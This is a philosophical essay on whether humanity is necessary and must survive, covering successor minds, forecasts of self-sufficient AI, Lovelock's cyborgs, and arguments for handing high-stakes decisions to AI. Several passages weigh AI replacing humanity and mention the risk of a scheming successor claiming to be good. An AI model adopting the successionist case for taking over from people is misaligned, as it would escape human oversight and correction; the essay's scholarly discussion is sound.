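# Is humanity necessary, and must it survive? The human species as a stage in a succession of minds

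## Needed now and required to last: two separate questions

Existential ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that asks whether human extinction would be good or bad, and whether it would be right or wrong to cause or allow it. Two of its questions are easy to confuse. One is whether humanity is necessary, in the sense that humans provide something worth having that nothing else can yet provide. The other is whether humanity must survive, in the sense that anyone has a permanent obligation to keep it in existence.

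An infant dies if nobody feeds and guards it, and few duties are stricter than its parent's in those years. But the parent has no duty to live forever. This is not only because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Suppose a drug could keep the parent alive for a thousand years. The child's need was real, but it ended when the child could look after itself, so it gives the parent no reason to keep taking the drug after that.

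Philosophers came late to these questions about the species. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) attributes the delay to two beliefs. One was the Great Chain of Being, an order of nature so complete that no link could go missing. The other was the Christian doctrine that humanity has a fixed part in God's plan. Both implied that human extinction was impossible, so philosophers had no reason to ask about it. Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Chain in the early 1800s, and Christianity began to lose influence among the educated classes soon afterwards. Even so, Torres dates systematic work on the full range of positions only to about 2015. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and people who seem to agree about extinction sometimes mean different things by the same word.

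Something can be needed now but not required to last, or the reverse. The table, which is a reconstruction rather than any one author's scheme, gives an everyday example of each combination and a matching view of humanity. The example of the Great Sphinx of Giza comes from Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who points out in *‘Humanity’* that people can want it to endure for later generations without wanting any more sphinxes.

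| Needed now? | Required to last? | Everyday example | Matching view of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Breathable air, which every generation depends on and owes to the next | Only human beings can ever act for moral reasons, so they must keep their kind going |
| Yes | No | An infant's parent | Human beings have work to do, perhaps including the making of later minds, and may stop when it is done |
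| No | Yes | The Great Sphinx of Giza | Later minds could do everything human beings do, and people must still preserve humanity for its own sake |
| No | No | Scaffolding round a finished building | Nothing depends on human beings, and nobody has to keep the species going |

Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest rather than to the Sphinx, because human beings die and statues do not. Someone who wants a forest to last must plant trees, but need not plant other forests. Requiring humanity to last therefore means requiring people to keep having enough children, which is much more demanding than guarding a monument.

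If humanity must last, the defensible requirement is that people keep it going for as long as they can and never choose to let it lapse. Jon Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that all species go extinct eventually. If that holds for *Homo sapiens*, nobody could fulfil a duty to make humanity last forever. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, avoids this problem by asking about survival up to some chosen date, which leaves open how long humanity continues after it.

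### Two inferences that fail

Even if humanity is needed now, it does not follow that it must always exist. A thing is instrumentally necessary when some end requires it, over some period, because nothing else available would secure that end. Lighthouse keepers, for example, were necessary until the lamps were automated. Such a need creates a permanent obligation only if the end will always matter, nothing else will ever serve it, and somebody has a duty to see it served. Hans Jonas, whose position Torres summarises in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), states such a duty explicitly. He held that human beings are the only creatures known to be capable of moral responsibility, and that people must not destroy the future possibility of such life. But this argument gives no reason to keep *Homo sapiens* in particular if other responsible creatures come to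 exist.

If humanity stops being needed, it does not follow that it is disposable. Nobody thinks it is acceptable to kill a parent once the child is thirty and self-sufficient. The inference rests on the assumption that humanity mattered only for what it did, which people who value humanity for its own sake deny. A conclusion about the species also does not automatically apply to its members. Even if the species had no value beyond its uses, each of the eight billion people now alive would still have a claim against being killed, and that claim never depended on their usefulness to the future.

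Although both arguments fail, their conclusions could still be true. Humanity might be required to last for some reason other than being needed.

### Value, reasons and obligation

A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about, as a vaccine is, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Finneron-Burns follows the philosopher Johann Frick in defining final value as independent of any instrumental value the thing may have for anyone. Friends are useful, for example, but most of the value of a friendship lies in the friendship itself. Several theorists hold that humanity also has final value, and that this adds a reason to prevent extinction beyond the welfare of future people. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, James Fanciullo disputes such views.

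Reasons also differ from obligations. A pro tanto reason has real weight, but other reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet someone for lunch is a reason to go, but a neighbour who needs driving to hospital is a stronger reason not to. An obligation is what a person must do after weighing all such reasons. Rueda uses the older phrase "prima facie" much as "pro tanto" is used here, for a principle with an important moral aim that other principles may override when they conflict with it.

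The difference matters because much writing on extinction concerns which outcomes would be better. Mogensen holds that a theory of better and worse outcomes has some bearing on what people ought to do, but he does not assume that nothing else does. So it could be better for humanity to survive even if nobody were obliged to ensure that it did. Finneron-Burns describes a case in which climate change threatens extinction, and the cuts in consumption needed to avert it might be so deep that living people would suffer. She is not sure that any value humanity has would outweigh that suffering.

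### Which humanity, and which extinction

In the narrow sense, humanity is the biological species *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when the last human being dies. In the broad sense, it also includes any descendants or created minds that carry on what is valuable in the species. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers. These minds were copied long ago from scans of human beings and are still psychologically much like them. Humanity would be extinct in the narrow sense but would survive in the broad sense, whether it was flourishing or suffering.

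There is no agreement on which of the two senses is right, and broad definitions vary. Torres reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Nick Bostrom's definition is broader and includes all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Torres observes that, under this definition, a superintelligent machine that killed everyone would itself be humanity. The choice of definition matters less the sooner extinction comes, because, as Mogensen notes, humanity and *Homo sapiens* would then be more likely to end together.

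A successor is a kind of mind that comes after human beings and owes its existence to them, by descent or by design. The computer minds in Mogensen's example are successors. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, uses the word more loosely, for anything that comes after us. If raccoons evolved into a reasoning species ten million years after the last human died, they would be successors in Torres's sense but not in the stricter one. Under either definition, a successor can fall outside humanity in the broad sense, as does Torres's example of a machine that kills everyone and then makes only paperclips.

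Torres counts at least six kinds of human extinction, a few of which matter here. Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything succeeds it. It would occur if genetically modified posthumans arose over a generation or two and the remaining unmodified people then died out. Final extinction is terminal extinction without successors, as would happen if an engineered pandemic killed everyone before humans had built or become anything else. Torres adds normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The paperclip machine would also be an example of this.

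Phyletic extinction is the end of a species by gradual change into another. Rueda describes one way this might happen, in which heritable genetic enhancements accumulate until the descendants form a new species that cannot interbreed with the old one. If whole populations changed together, nobody would have to die early, and no single death would mark the end. *Homo sapiens* would still have disappeared, so phyletic extinction is a route to terminal extinction, but it is not final because it leaves successors.

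These labels vary between texts. Torres's 2023 article uses "final extinction" for extinction that leaves no successors. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced a survey on the subject, and a reply in the comments on the survey's behalf calls the same thing "terminal extinction". Torres openly opposes transhumanism, the movement to take humanity beyond its present biology by technology, and much of the 2023 article is polemic, but people on either side of that dispute can use the definitions.

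All these kinds of extinction involve a distinction between going extinct, the process by which a species ends, and being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused human extinction. Both answer yes. One is thinking only of the suffering and of some eight billion lives cut short. The other is also thinking of everyone who would now never exist, and cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people. Sagan assumed a steady population, lives of a hundred years and another ten million years of survival, which implies about five billion people alive at any time, over 100,000 successive lifetimes. The two people would disagree if, instead of a pandemic, everyone freely decided to have no children and the species died out over a century or so. The first would have nothing to object to, while the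 second would still see most of the loss.

### Three claims about ending

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with a *New York Times* interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated. His hesitation is compatible with at least three different thoughts: that humanity may end, that it would be no loss if it did, and that it ought to end. These are claims about permission, value and obligation, respectively. The third implies the first, because whatever people ought to do, they may do, but there is no other simple entailment among them.

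An act can be permissible and still cause a loss. If the last speakers of a language raise their children in the language of the wider country, they do nothing wrong, but something valuable disappears.

Even if nothing would be lost by humanity's absence, that would not make ending humanity permissible either. Torres calls positions "equivalence views" if they hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad, and that being extinct adds nothing. The essay *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* takes this view and compares the fear of extinction to the confusion of death with dying that Epicurus diagnosed. But people who hold such views can be as alarmed by catastrophe as anyone. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, regards the violent death of everybody as an almost unimaginable evil. If humanity could end only through killing, ending it would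 be impermissible, however little the empty world would lack. What Torres calls "further-loss" views count being extinct as an additional harm. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought this harm so great that he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy.

Those whom Torres calls pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Even this is a claim about value, and it can be modest. Simon Knutsson, one of Torres's examples, thinks an empty world is the best possible world but declines to call it good. An argument that we are obliged to end humanity would require further premises, including some about which means are acceptable. David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, accepts extinction only through people not having children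 and rules out killing.

Arguments about successors also lead to this conclusion. Successionism holds that humanity should give way to better artificial minds. Derek Shiller, whose argument Torres quotes in the 2023 article, reasons from what people could do for future generations "at a comparatively small cost to ourselves", so he accepts that people would lose something. Rueda raises objections to the principle behind a possible duty of self-extinction, but first describes the duty as a sacrifice on behalf of a better species. If that description is right, the duty would require people to give up something of value, and an argument for it has to show that the gain is worth the loss.

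## What humanity is needed for, and for how long

Humanity is instrumentally necessary for an end E over a period T if no available alternative would secure E during T without it. This definition is a reconstruction, but the arguments that philosophers and forecasters make about human indispensability fit it well.

Humanity is necessary for keeping the world's power stations running over the next year, because nothing else could operate and repair them. Whether it will be necessary for that over the next century depends on what people build. Humanity is not necessary for keeping the forests growing for any length of time. A possible replacement for humanity does not make it unnecessary until that replacement is available, since a repair robot that exists only as a drawing cannot restart a turbine.

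Often nobody knows whether an alternative would achieve the purpose humanity serves. It may then make sense to keep humanity going, even though the alternative might already be enough.

### Moral agency

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for caring about humanity in particular because humans are "the only beings we know of that are responsive to moral reasons" (quoted in Finneron-Burns). Beavers and viruses also change the world, but as far as anyone knows, only people can ask whether things ought to be different and act on the answer. Ord thinks that if people fail, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world. Hans Jonas based a duty on much the same premise, but Ord's observation gives even someone who doubts that duty a reason to care about humanity.

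This end requires people with working faculties, not just living members of the species. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, perhaps for a very long time, but no one could respond to moral reasons any more.

People with working faculties have a mixed moral record. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the same book, sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries and a marked rise in political equality. He also points to continuing injustices, including how the meat industry treats billions of animals. So people do respond to moral reasons, but they can take centuries to do so.

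Ord wants the word "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. So *Homo sapiens* would no longer be necessary for this end once such agents existed and could keep themselves going. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes an imagined being, Artemis, who could serve as a standard for recognising them. Artemis can think about what is right and valuable, reliably forms reasonably accurate and coherent judgements about it, responds to them appropriately, and is competent at finding out the facts she needs. A program that gives good moral advice on request would meet only part of this standard, because it might not act on the advice itself.

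Even then, the answer depends on exactly what the end is. One kind of moral agent is enough if E is only that some moral agents exist. But if E is to minimize the risk of losing them all, two kinds are safer than one, particularly if a disease that kills one cannot affect the other, and humanity would not become superfluous when a second kind appeared.

### Consciousness

None of the conditions that Artemis meets includes feeling, so a world might contain agents who reliably did the right thing but had no experiences. Many people would think that something had gone badly wrong with such a world, which suggests a different goal, which is to keep consciousness in existence.

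If the goal is only that conscious minds continue to exist, humanity is not required, because dogs and crows are probably conscious and could survive without us. The goal has to be something like preserving conscious minds that can also understand the world, make things and care about each other in the ways people do. The alternatives to humanity are then altered human descendants or machines. There would be little reason to doubt that descendants with brains much like ours were conscious, but there is plenty of reason to doubt it of machines, because no agreed test for machine consciousness exists.

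*AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) questions how much a world of artificial successors would be worth if nobody in it were conscious. The paper is a commentary on a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who want people to prepare such successors in case a pandemic or runaway climate change wipes humanity out. It asks the reader to imagine being offered many extra years of life as a sleepwalker, able to acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at the piano but never aware of any of it. It suggests, without survey evidence, that few people would want those years. It then describes a world in which systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer, and doubts that such a world would have much value.

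Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing an interview with Mogensen, report his view that consciousness might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a being to deserve moral consideration. A creature on the sea floor that experiences only a faint brightness from the sun is conscious, but it might have no moral claim on anyone. A being with real desires can arguably be better or worse off depending on whether it gets what it wants, and desire may not require experience. If Mogensen is right, unfeeling successors could matter morally, and a test for consciousness would miss part of what counts. But it would not follow that a world of such beings is as good as one in which people enjoy their lives.

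Uncertainty about whether machines are conscious is therefore a reason to keep humanity. Each of us knows from our own experience that at least one human being is conscious, and replacing people with machines would risk replacing conscious beings with ones that are not. This reason would no longer hold if someone found a reliable test for consciousness and the machines passed it. It does not count against Lavazza and Vilaça's insurance in the same way, because if a pandemic has already killed everyone, machines that may not be conscious do not displace anybody who is.

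People also have obligations under the same uncertainty. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews the ethical principles that Birch has proposed for beings whose sentience is in doubt. It argues that if certain principles are correct, recent science and engineering imply that humanity deserves "radical deprioritization", but it leaves open whether to accept that conclusion or give up the principles. Either way, someone who appeals to doubt about machine consciousness to protect humanity cannot treat machines as if they certainly feel nothing.

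### Building successors and keeping them running

Designed successors need someone to make them. James Lovelock, who proposed that living things and their surroundings form a self-regulating system he called Gaia, thought electronic life anywhere would need organic life to come first and help bring it into being. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) could see no way for electronic life to arise unaided from the chemicals and conditions found on planets. By "cyborgs" he meant beings made entirely of engineered materials that would design and build themselves, starting from the AI systems people have already made.

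Today's machines would not last long without people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes what would have to change. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

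To stay switched on, a self-sufficient population of AI systems would have to maintain and replace its power stations and data centres. To grow, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power sources. Eventually it would need new science to get round shortages. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked these abilities, but she thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

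The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra about the timing. Their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, starts from the robots now in production. As Cotra understands it, manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not yet very useful. She suspects that their brains are a bigger problem than their bodies. Lee sees the bodies as a bigger obstacle than she does. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth running.

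Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the necessary knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their equipment and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip factories, because so much of the knowledge is held by the people who maintain particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

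AI systems depend on people for direction as well as labour. In January, Cotra noted that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and so did worse on long, open-ended projects. By her account, Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best models, could not run a profitable vending machine. In June, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but conceded that current models hallucinate, struggle with long tasks and lack consistent preferences over time. These are observers' impressions of particular models, and they go out of date quickly.

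The need for human direction may well end before the need for human labour, leaving humanity necessary only for physical work. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population served by unskilled workers who wore head cameras and took instructions through earpieces. Lee thought such a society would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people can do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would not put up with it. Cotra suggested that it might need only thousands of workers, around the edges of automated industry. Lee expected far more, perhaps tens of millions, because one person has to be at the mine in Chile and another has to climb the telephone pole.

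That period could be short. Cotra expects AI systems to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to the interview summary *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*. These systems could use human labour to build robots, and within another year or two might be running chip factories, repairs and the supply of raw materials without people. Lee gives AI less than a 10% chance of becoming self-sufficient within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

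Lee is cautious largely because delivery robots and self-driving cars have spread more slowly than he expected, while Cotra relies on rapid progress in AI and the commercial pressure to automate. Neither kind of evidence settles the date. On the question of necessity, though, they disagree mostly about T. Both think the need will probably end, and their central guesses are about forty years apart, a very short time in the life of a species.

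### Lovelock's bargain with the machines

Even machines that could do without human workers might need other living things. Lovelock based an unusually cheerful forecast on this idea in *Novacene* (2019). The Sun gives out more heat as it ages, but plants on land and in the sea have kept the Earth's surface cool by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air. Electronic beings would be as vulnerable to overheating as people are, so they would have an interest in keeping the living Earth working. They and we would need each other and would not go to war.

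The argument is weakest where it moves from the need for life to the need for humans. Vegetation removes carbon dioxide from the air, while people have lately been adding more. Lovelock's partial answer, in the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, was that the human function is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But he expected cyborgs to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. On his premises, the machines would have a reason to protect forests and plankton, and humans would benefit only if they did not get in the way. Lovelock was open about this, and thought that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans, much as Londoners go to Kew Gardens to look at the plants.

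Lovelock said the new beings would need the organic world "initially at least", and he hoped people would have a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the change. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* identifies two developments in the book that could end this dependence. The machines might see no reason to stay on Earth, or they might replace photosynthesis with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen that animals breathe. The Economist's review, *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, adds that the cyborgs would probably use other kinds of geoengineering to cool the planet. If those methods worked well enough alone, the machines would no longer need living things to keep the planet cool, and Lovelock's guarantee would lapse even if they stayed on Earth.

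### Judging the successor

Someone also has to decide whether a successor is good, and asking it is not enough, because a bad successor that wanted to take over would also say it was good.

Bentham's Bulldog lists what people should look for before they hand most critical decisions to AI. There should be strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming. They should be good at moral philosophy and willing to revise their values when they meet a better argument, but otherwise stable in what they want. They should also be intelligent enough for the decisions in question and have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. So even on this view, which welcomes the handover, people are needed until it takes place to judge whether AI is ready. For example, Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers to find out whether AI has become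 better at philosophy than the best humans.

Humans may not be good judges. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people have every virtue only to a limited degree, and that they would generally ignore an AI that told them the best future was one they found unappealing. Human judgement about the animals in Ord's example has been slow to improve. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often rate a future run by AIs whose goals do not match human preferences as nearly worthless because they picture a machine obsessed with paperclips. Part of the evidence is the author's own Twitter poll, which is weak support, but people plausibly would rate a successor lower for being strange.

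Still, a poor judge is necessary if no better one is available. A medical school's first examiners may have been mediocre doctors, but someone had to examine the first students before those students could examine others. Human judges would likewise be needed only until people had good independent grounds for trusting the judgement of some other kind of mind. Before then, accepting a bad successor would be a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. People could reconsider a successor they had rejected, but if they stepped aside for a bad one, there might be nobody able to correct the error.

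### When it pays to wait

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much that difference can be worth. Suppose a human future is worth 40, and a future with successors is worth 100 if they are what we hope and 0 if they are not. The chance that they are is 0.6. People can replace humanity now, never replace it, or wait for a reliable test and replace humanity only if the successors pass. Waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 5, whatever the test result.

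| Choice | Successors are what we hope (0.6) | They are not (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Never replace | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait for the test | 95 | 35 | 71 |

The expected value is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Replacing humanity now beats never replacing it, but waiting beats both. Waiting would be worth 76 if no value were lost by it, so it beats replacing humanity now as long as the loss is less than 16. That 16 is the 0.4 chance that the successors are bad, multiplied by the 40 that people would give up by making room for them.

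The more confident people are that successors will be good, the less a test is worth to them. If waiting lowers the score by 5, they should replace humanity without waiting once the chance of good successors rises above 0.875. A test that passed a quarter of the bad successors by mistake would reduce the value of waiting from 71 to 67. But a bad successor might be much worse than nothing. If it filled the world with suffering and scored −50, replacing now would be worth only 40, and waiting would be the best choice as long as it lowered the score by less than 36.

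The model also leaves out the risk that humanity won't survive until the result comes in. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, puts the risk to humanity's future this century at about one in six, a rough personal estimate. If a catastrophe during the wait would leave nothing of value, a hundred-year wait at that level of risk would be worth about 58, slightly less than replacing humanity now. A ten-year wait at the same rate would be worth about 70. So if there is reason to wait for a test, there is also reason to develop it quickly and to keep humanity safe in the meantime.

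The case for waiting also assumes that nobody can undo the replacement. Ord points out that humanity usually learns by trial and error, which fails for irrevocable losses. If humanity could somehow be brought back for the same loss of 5, and people could tell that the successors had failed, replacing first would be worth 74, more than waiting. Extinction would probably be final, but people could undo some smaller steps, such as letting AI make a limited set of decisions for a trial period.

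The table also puts both futures on one scale, so someone who denies that they are comparable cannot use it. Someone who values humanity for its own sake can add that value to the human future's 40, but if the other figures stay the same, the total would have to reach about 92 before never replacing humanity was better than waiting. The table counts only how good the outcomes are, so it cannot show whether anyone may replace people who object.

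Finally, every row is based on the assumption that people and successors cannot both have a future. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an arrangement in which people keep the resources near Earth and AI puts distant parts of space to better use. If something like that could secure most of the 100 without giving up the 40, nobody would have to choose between them.

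## Whether anyone is owed humanity's survival

Even if a successor could do everything that humanity does, people might still owe it to someone to keep humanity going. A duty is usually owed to somebody. A man who promised his dying brother that he would look after the dog, for example, wrongs his brother if he abandons it. But some duties seem to be owed to nobody. Someone who finds a forgotten masterpiece in an empty house probably should not burn it, though it is hard to say whom they would wrong by burning it.

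Whether a duty is owed to someone affects how it can end. It can end when the person to whom it is owed waives it or has received everything due. If the duty isn't owed to anyone, there is nobody who can waive it.

People could owe humanity's survival to those who do not exist yet, to the dead, or to one another. They could hardly owe it to other animals, given how humans treat animals. Mogensen quotes the philosopher Paul Taylor, who thought the living world as a whole would most likely greet human extinction with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'"

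### The people who would never live

In Henry Sidgwick's "greatest of conceivable crimes", nobody dies early. People simply stop having children, so any victims are people who never exist. The accusation depends on an argument with three premises:

1. A life worth living makes the world better, other things being equal.
2. If humanity survives, the lives to come will contain more good than bad overall.
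3. People have a reason, and perhaps a duty, to make the world better when they can.

If all three are true, people have a reason to keep humanity going, and that reason is stronger the more people would live if humanity survived. Fanciullo defends a view of this kind, in which the value of humanity's future is just the sum of the good and bad in future lives.

Derek Parfit's best-known illustration of the argument compares three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. In a population of eight billion, the smaller catastrophe kills 7.92 billion people, and the larger one kills another 80 million. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the smaller catastrophe is 99 times as great as the difference between the two catastrophes. Parfit thought the difference between the two catastrophes was much greater, because killing everyone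 also destroys everything that the survivors' descendants would have had.

The smaller catastrophe would leave 80 million survivors, enough to continue the species. Torres cites estimates that a human population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to persist, and 80 million is 2,000 times the higher figure. If 500 trillion people would otherwise have lived in the future, as Carl Sagan estimated, human extinction would prevent about 63,000 lives for every person the smaller catastrophe kills.

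The second premise is a hopeful forecast. Parfit himself wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good, which, as Mogensen remarks, falls far short of saying that they will.

Philosophers argue more about the first premise. When a couple decide not to have a child, few people think they have made the world worse by not adding a happy life to it. This reaction reflects what John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson held a form of utilitarianism that fits this intuition, in which an outcome can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody. He saw nothing bad in everyone freely choosing to have no children, even if humanity died out as a result, and concluded that nobody has an obligation to perpetuate humanity.

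Neutrality is harder to state than it looks. Mogensen explains why with examples like the following, adapted from Broome, in which each number represents how well a person's life goes.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | Never exists |
| Q | 5 | 5 |
| R | 5 | 6 |
| S | 6 | 1 |

If "neutral" means "exactly as good", then P is exactly as good as both Q and R, so Q and R must be equally good. But R is better for Ben than Q and no worse for Ana. A defender of neutrality therefore has to say that neither P nor Q is better, and that they are not exactly equal either.

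Q is better than S, because the same two people exist in both, and in Q they have more welfare in total and share it equally. If S were better than P, then Q would be better than P as well, which neutrality rules out. So S is not better than P. This is odd, because Ana is better off in S and the only other change, adding Ben, is supposed to make no difference. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because Ben's existence cancels Ana's gain. Similar reasoning shows that it can also cancel a loss, since a world with Ana and Ben both at 4 is not worse than P, even though Ana is worse off in it.

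Nils Holtug argued that people who see no value in adding happy lives, but think that adding miserable ones makes the world worse, must prefer extinction, because some future people will certainly be miserable. That does not follow if neutrality is greedy, so that adding happy people can cancel the badness of the miserable lives. But adding happy people may also cancel whatever else is good about humanity's future, such as scientific progress, and then survival would not be better than extinction even if every future life went well.

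Even if the first premise is true, it is unclear whom people would wrong by letting humanity die out. Any children they have cannot complain of being left out, and if they stop having children, nobody exists to complain. A utilitarian can accept this and say that people have a duty to make the world better, even though they owe this duty to no one in particular.

That duty does not require *Homo sapiens*, because happy successors would fulfil it just as well. Torres reports that some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, count on at least 10^58 digital people. The duty also does not require humanity to last for any particular length of time. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, points out that the argument favours a universe with a single vast generation over one with a trillion generations if the single generation has higher total welfare.

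### Jonas on responsibility

Hans Jonas based his argument for human survival on responsibility, rather than on how happy future people will be. Human beings are the only creatures known to be capable of responsibility, and he traced this capacity to human freedom. They are, in a phrase Torres quotes, "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". If they disappeared, the moral universe would disappear too, which Jonas thought would be extremely bad. He concluded that we must not destroy the future possibility of such life.

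Under Jonas's imperative, it would be wrong for everyone to remain childless, but not for an individual to be celibate. Responsible life remains possible when one person has no children, but it would become impossible if everyone stopped having children and nothing else could take responsibility. Sidgwick reached the same verdict because of the happiness that would be lost if everyone remained childless.

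Responsible beings have duties, but it does not follow that there ought to be responsible beings. People ought to keep their promises, but nobody has to make more promises so that more are kept. Knutzen similarly argues that we ought to have just institutions if humanity continues, but that this is not a reason for humanity to continue. On this view, a world without responsible beings would contain no neglected duties, because there would be nobody to neglect them.

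Jonas therefore needs the further premise that responsibility is good in itself. Someone might support it by imagining a planet full of suffering animals, with nobody able to recognise that they need help. Many people would find something missing there. But the missing thing seems to be help, which would make responsibility valuable for what responsible beings do rather than in itself. The example is also an awkward defence of human survival in particular, because people have caused a great deal of animal suffering.

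If Jonas is right, the duty has no natural end, because the world never reaches a point where it has had enough responsibility. But a successor could take over the duty. A being like Mogensen's Artemis, who judges well what is right and acts on it, would preserve the moral universe if she were free in Jonas's sense.

### Bennett's unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett accepted neutrality, denying that the happiness of possible people was any reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to carry on. He saw the human past as an exciting story with long endeavours still under way, and thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". He mentioned a possible prima facie duty to finish important business, but in the end he treated his attachment to humanity as a personal preference that others need not share.

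Knutzen tries to turn the preference into a reason. He starts with projects that have a goal, which philosophers call telic. Science is telic because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art probably isn't, because it has no final goal to reach. Picasso is supposed to have said after visiting the cave at Lascaux that "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years". Continuing art may be valuable, and Knutzen calls this perpetuation-value. But only a telic project like science can have progress-value, which is the value of completing it.

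He argues that humanity has started some telic projects with valuable goals, that it would be good to complete them or at least get further, and that extinction would prevent this. The goals have to be worth reaching for some independent reason. For example, a climber halfway up a cliff has no reason to continue merely because the climb is unfinished.

Knutzen thinks the case for humanity continuing has to rest on aims like knowledge, even though moral aims are often more urgent. Feeding the hungry may matter more than sending another probe into space, but it is something to do for people if they exist, not a reason for them to continue existing. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be such a reason.

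Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for future people to find a unified theory of all physical forces even if it left them no better off. A utilitarian might reply that scientific progress is valuable only because it makes people's lives better. Knutzen also imagines humanity choosing between a long future of little cultural achievement and a shorter one in which it reaches its full potential. If average welfare is the same in both, the longer future contains more total welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful, and a person could reasonably want it.

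Scientific discovery over millennia can be compared, uncomfortably, to a chain of people holding lights whose pattern would look beautiful from space, although nobody will ever see it. If the people in the chain get nothing out of it either, the exercise is pointless, and perhaps the same is true of the discoveries. Knutzen replies that scientists are pursuing something of real value, and that people find meaning in taking part. This reply works as long as people care about the answers, but it would be less convincing if the last scientists had lost interest and were finishing the job only because their ancestors had begun it.

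Knutzen hopes that the argument will appeal to people who, like Bennett, think that adding happy people is neutral. Greedy neutrality makes it harder to persuade them. Completing science would be good, but billions of extra people may have to live in the meantime, and adding them might cancel that good. A supporter could answer that the value of a project gives people a reason to continue it even when neither outcome is better overall. The argument would then be about what people should do with work they have already begun, rather than about which outcome is better.

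Many people have a stake in the completion of science, though nobody is owed it the way a creditor is owed payment. Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the first runners share in a victory they do not live to see.

The comparison also helps in thinking about humanity's successors, which Knutzen does not discuss at length. If humans made the successors, taught them what we knew and handed over the open problems, it would be natural to say that the same team had finished the race. If raccoons evolved intelligence long after our extinction and worked out physics from scratch, another team would have won a different race. Nature would be understood in both cases, but humanity's business would be finished only in the first.

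The argument from unfinished business no longer applies once the work is complete or no more progress is possible. Knutzen accepts that it would no longer count against extinction if humanity one day had no valuable goals left to reach. Other arguments might, and he offers this one as only one of several reasons for humanity to survive.

### Debts to the dead

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in a 2020 paper, whose central steps Fanciullo quotes, that letting humanity end could wrong people who have already died. Some past people made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of the species. Their sacrifices will be worthwhile only if those generations exist and have lives worth living. People alive now would wrong these past people by making their sacrifices pointless, so present people have a duty to the dead to see that humanity continues.

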